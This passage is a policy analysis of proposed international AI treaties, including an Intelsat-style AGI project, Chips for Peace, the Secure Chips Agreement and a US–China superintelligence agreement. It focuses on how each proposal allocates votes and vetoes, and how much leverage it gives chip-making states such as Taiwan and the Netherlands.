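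The calculation would be much harder than for ozone. Laboratories don't need access to the factory that made a CFC to study how it breaks down, but AI companies keep many of their most efficient methods secret. Public benchmarks would show improvements only after a company had released a model, and the gain would vary by task. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. An agency using one figure for all tasks would set the quota too high for some and too low for others.

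## Intelsat and AI treaty proposals: what they give chip-making states

Researchers who draft AI treaties have mostly modeled them on agreements about satellites and nuclear energy, not wheat or coffee. One proposal copies the weighted voting of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which a group of governments set up in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite system. Three others would use control over chips to enforce limits on AI, but would give no country votes for making chips. Depending on the proposal, chip-making states would get anything from a joint veto to no seat at all.

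### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Intelsat's members financed the satellites together, paid for the service they used and received a return on their capital. Their votes depended on how much they used the system. At first there was no satellite traffic to measure, so the negotiators estimated each country's use from its international telephone calls, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which favoured the United States because of its links to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

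Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. Forethought puts the resulting American minimum at 50.5 per cent. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since reducing the American share of 60.1 per cent by 17 per cent gives 49.9 per cent, but the purpose was clearly to preserve an American majority.

The United States could therefore settle ordinary matters alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so it needed some European votes too. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries even if all of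 Europe objected.

Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would have needed 6.6 percentage points from its allies with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and 16.2 points with 50.5 per cent. Intelsat's fixed margin required the same amount of allied support whatever the American share. In practice, the members made most of their decisions unanimously.

The United States had promised to renegotiate these favourable terms. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 per cent, the same as the coffee cap, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

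Intelsat had no separate group for suppliers and hardly needed one, because the largest user also had the best satellite technology and controlled the rockets. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the means. In AI, the largest user depends on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Allocating votes by use would give those suppliers very few votes, so a treaty modelled on Intelsat has to bring them in by some other means.

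### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Several governments would own a joint project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. The proposal is tentative, and Forethought has no current plans to develop it further.

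The nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Founders would pay in proportion to their equity shares, which would also determine their votes.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
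| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries in good standing are those that keep to the project's limits on training, whether or not they join. Half of their 10 per cent would be split equally among them and half by population. Companies and individuals could own equity but not vote.

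Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Two-thirds of nine is six, so any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block a major decision. Forethought doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent. If they shared it equally, each would have 1.875 per cent and these four would have 7.5 per cent in total. The table assumes this equal split and treats all equity as carrying votes.

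| Founders in favour | Number | Their votes | Votes if all non-founders agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 67% | 100% | Passes |
| All except the Netherlands | 8 | 65.1% | 98.1% | Passes with 1.6 points from non-founders |
| The Five Eyes countries | 5 | 59.5% | 92.5% | Fails, one founder short |
| All except the United States | 8 | 15% | 48% | Fails, too few votes |

A major decision thus needs the United States and at least one of the four chip countries. This gives the chip countries much more influence than 7.5 per cent of the votes normally would. The rule resembles the separate majority for equipment-making countries that a chip treaty could borrow from the coffee agreement, except that the chip countries share their group with the Five Eyes countries.

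The founders' test matters even more if the project counts only equity that carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could meet the voting test alone, and only the founders' test would restrain it.

The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix does not include that test. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, so the four chip countries could not block anything by themselves, even if they held all of the smaller founders' 15 per cent. They would have a veto only if the negotiators added such a test.

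Even with the rule, the veto has gaps. New Zealand, which has no comparable role in chipmaking, would count for as much as the Netherlands. The Dutch would need three allies to block a decision, although they can stop the supply of ASML's machines on their own. The list of major decisions also omits the number of chips the project buys, so the United States could set that number alone, even though it may matter more to a chip-making country than the model's values do.

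The proposal also has technical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. If each founder could use the switches alone, the Netherlands could stop the project, which it can't do with its votes. The United States might well refuse this. A milder version would let each founder disable only the processors it owned.

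### Taiwan's place in the proposal

Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China would not be a founder either, because the United States would presumably object. Both could join later and buy equity, with Taiwan using the name Chinese Taipei.

If Taiwan bought all 23 per cent of the equity on sale, it would own more than the eight smaller founders combined. It would still have no say in the founders' test, and it would fall short of the one-third of votes needed to block a major decision alone. Germany, which makes far fewer advanced chips, would have a founder's vote from the start.

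The project would nevertheless rely heavily on Taiwan. The benefits Forethought lists for the United States include priority for the newest chips, expansion by TSMC and ASML, and promises from suppliers not to sell to countries that break the project's rules. Taiwan would accept some of the most important obligations without the protection the other chip suppliers receive.

Leaving Taiwan out would remove one Chinese objection, but probably not the largest. China would still have to give up independent training of frontier models and accept an American majority on ordinary decisions. Excluding Taiwan may also bring little benefit because China has joined organisations alongside it before, when China could agree to Taiwan's name in the organisation and the order of entry.

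### Turning supply power into a seat

The chip countries would gain their founding seats by bargaining. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to deny the United States AI processors or lithography machines, or to supply China instead. It admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to take greater risks if they believe AGI is close and fear that another country will control it.

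This bargaining power may not last. Forethought notes that the United States would depend less on TSMC and ASML if it built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. A supplier therefore has good reason to trade its current advantage for a permanent vote.

European governments accepted weak terms in Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 partly because they expected to be stronger by the time they renegotiated. The AGI proposal also begins with an interim treaty, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But the chip suppliers might be weaker by then, because the project would already have its chips and could use its own AI to improve chip production.

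### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

Other proposals use chips as a condition of membership. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) asks governments to commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping countries outside the agreement from undermining either effort. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states that accepted the terms could join.

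Members would negotiate common safety standards, which a central organisation would issue and each government would write into national law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A government that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

O'Keefe gives no voting rule for adopting standards or expelling a member. The lack of a rule for expulsion matters more, since expulsion could cut off a country's AI industry, while standards would not bind governments directly. The chip-making states would also have to enforce any expulsion. If the Netherlands or Taiwan thought one unfair, it could keep selling to the expelled country regardless of the vote.

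O'Keefe expects the allies to want formal procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". An early version of the agreement might resemble CoCom, where unanimity provided that check. Countries likely to receive benefits would help design the terms, so buyers would have some influence. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join, which would exclude China, but warns that the agreement would be much weaker without China if China learned to make its own advanced chips.

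Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a similar bargain in more detail. An International AI Agency would set and monitor safety standards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed to meet those standards. The model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on international safeguards.

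Belfield thinks the agreement would work if the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea actively participated. But the proposal doesn't specify who would judge compliance or what majority they would need. Each supplier's influence would come from its control over exports.

The restricted countries would have little say. Belfield expects that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits, and that critics would call the division between suppliers and buyers unfair. Belfield replies that a country could regain access by complying, which China could not do under the American controls of 2024. This gives buyers a reason to follow the rules but no part in writing them. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

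Some of the technology Belfield discusses could give suppliers a veto without a council. Designers could build chips that start a large training run only after several parties approve it with cryptographic keys. Other chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new electronic licence. A chip-making state that held one of the keys could restrict chips it had already sold, as well as new supplies. But the technology still needs development, and buyers would be reluctant to install chips that a foreign government could switch off.

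Belfield discusses voting directly only for a separate idea, a joint AI project led by the United States. The options are consensus, one vote for each country, and a system like the International Monetary Fund's, which adds votes for financial contributions. Belfield fears that any of them could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, and expects Washington to consult its partners and then decide. The partners could still object or leave. A threat to leave from a country such as the Netherlands would be serious, but making it over every disagreement would soon destroy the partnership.

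### A council of the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a more restrictive draft treaty. It would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute, an American group, believes superintelligence could cause human extinction.

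The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic calculations), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

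An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they could vote only if they gained a seat on the council.

The council would have broad powers over the chip industry. The technical body would monitor chip plants and track each new AI chip to its data centre. Members could generally trade AI chips among themselves, but every transfer of equipment for making them would need the council's consensus. The council could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips.

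The Netherlands would therefore need American and Chinese consent before ASML could ship a machine for AI chips to South Korea or Taiwan. China could block a sale to Taiwan, and the Dutch would have no vote. South Korea would have no vote on a production limit either. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with particular leverage over AI development, which could include the Netherlands and South Korea, but they leave the choice to negotiation, and each added state would gain a veto.

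For Taiwan, they suggest copying its arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. A similar arrangement would avoid a dispute over statehood. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be subject to production limits set by the United States and China, which claims Taiwan as its territory.

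China's position is much stronger here than in the other proposals. It would face severe restrictions but could veto any change to them. The United States would have the same veto, which makes it easier for each to accept limits on itself. However, either could also block action against its own interests. For example, a special inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Routine monitoring and each country's intelligence services would have to make up for this.

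Consensus would also make limits hard to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold would weaken much as a fixed chip quota would. To slow this trend, their draft would ban research into better training methods. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the scheduled cut in CFCs took effect unless a large majority stopped it.

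### What gives a country its say

| Proposal | Members | Source of a vote or veto | Voice for restricted states | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; other countries and companies can buy equity | Equity, plus a founder's seat for major decisions | Countries that buy equity can vote | Build AGI under shared control, ahead of rivals |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and democratic allies; open to most states that accept the terms | No voting rule given | Members negotiate the standards; outsiders have no vote | Prevent catastrophes and share benefits |
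| Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and chip-supplying allies; open to states that comply | No voting rule given; suppliers control exports | None specified; compliance restores access | Keep advanced chips from states without adequate safeguards |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Led by the United States and China; open to all states | A seat on the Executive Council | China has a veto; most other members have no vote | Halt progress towards superintelligence |

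No published proposal for an AI agency appears to weight votes by chip output or installed compute. Forethought's draft comes closest, because it lets members contribute goods and services as well as money. If Taiwan supplied chips worth a tenth of the project's investment, it could reasonably ask for a tenth of the equity.

This would avoid some of the difficulties of counting a country's whole output. The project would know how many chips it had received and what they were worth, so it wouldn't need to estimate the capacity of factories in China or trace re-exports through Hong Kong. But countries would earn votes by helping the project, so a country that limited its chip production for safety would earn none for doing so.

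### The case for chip-based votes

The best argument for chip-based votes is that the agreement needs countries that can stop the supply of chips to want to stay in it. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a supplier and staying outside is worth 6, but the council might adopt a rule that would reduce the value of membership by 20. If the supplier can't block the rule, membership is worth less than staying outside once the chance of adoption exceeds one in five. If it can block the rule, it has reason to stay. The other members may prefer to give up the rule rather than lose the supplier.

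The argument supports a right to block decisions, which differs from votes in proportion to output. On the OECD's figures, Taiwan would have 489 of the 1,000 exporting votes, nearly enough to block an ordinary decision alone, while the Netherlands would have almost none. Forethought's founding seats protect the Dutch better than votes based on chip output would.

One advantage of proportional votes over fixed seats is that they change with the industry. If India became a leading chipmaker, Forethought's formula would give it no founder's vote, while Germany would keep its vote even if the industry stopped needing German optics. A treaty could require a review of the list of founders every few years, much as the IAEA's board decides which countries are most advanced in nuclear technology. Existing founders might resist giving up their seats, but members would not have to argue over each percentage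 point of output.

### Votes as a reward for building more chips

Allocating votes by output would also encourage governments to expand production. Suppose four countries each make a quarter of the world's AI chips and have 250 votes. If one doubles its output, it gets 400 votes and the others fall to 200 each. If the others then double theirs, all four are back at 250 votes, but the world is making twice as many chips. Leaving aside the cost of the factories, each government is better off expanding, whatever the others do.

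Tying votes to investment has a similar effect. Forethought proposes selling equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, which might be three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Intelsat could safely reward use because its members wanted more people to use satellites, but an agency meant to restrain AI capabilities would be rewarding the growth it was supposed to limit.

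The coffee agreement offers a partial remedy. Its exporting members received votes according to their export quotas, so planting more coffee did not automatically bring more votes. A chip agency could likewise limit world production, divide the total into national quotas and base votes on those. Factories built beyond a country's quota would then bring it no extra votes.

But the quotas would decide both how much each country could sell and how many votes it had, which would make them harder to negotiate. If the negotiators started from recent output, governments would also have a reason to build as many factories as they could before the talks began.
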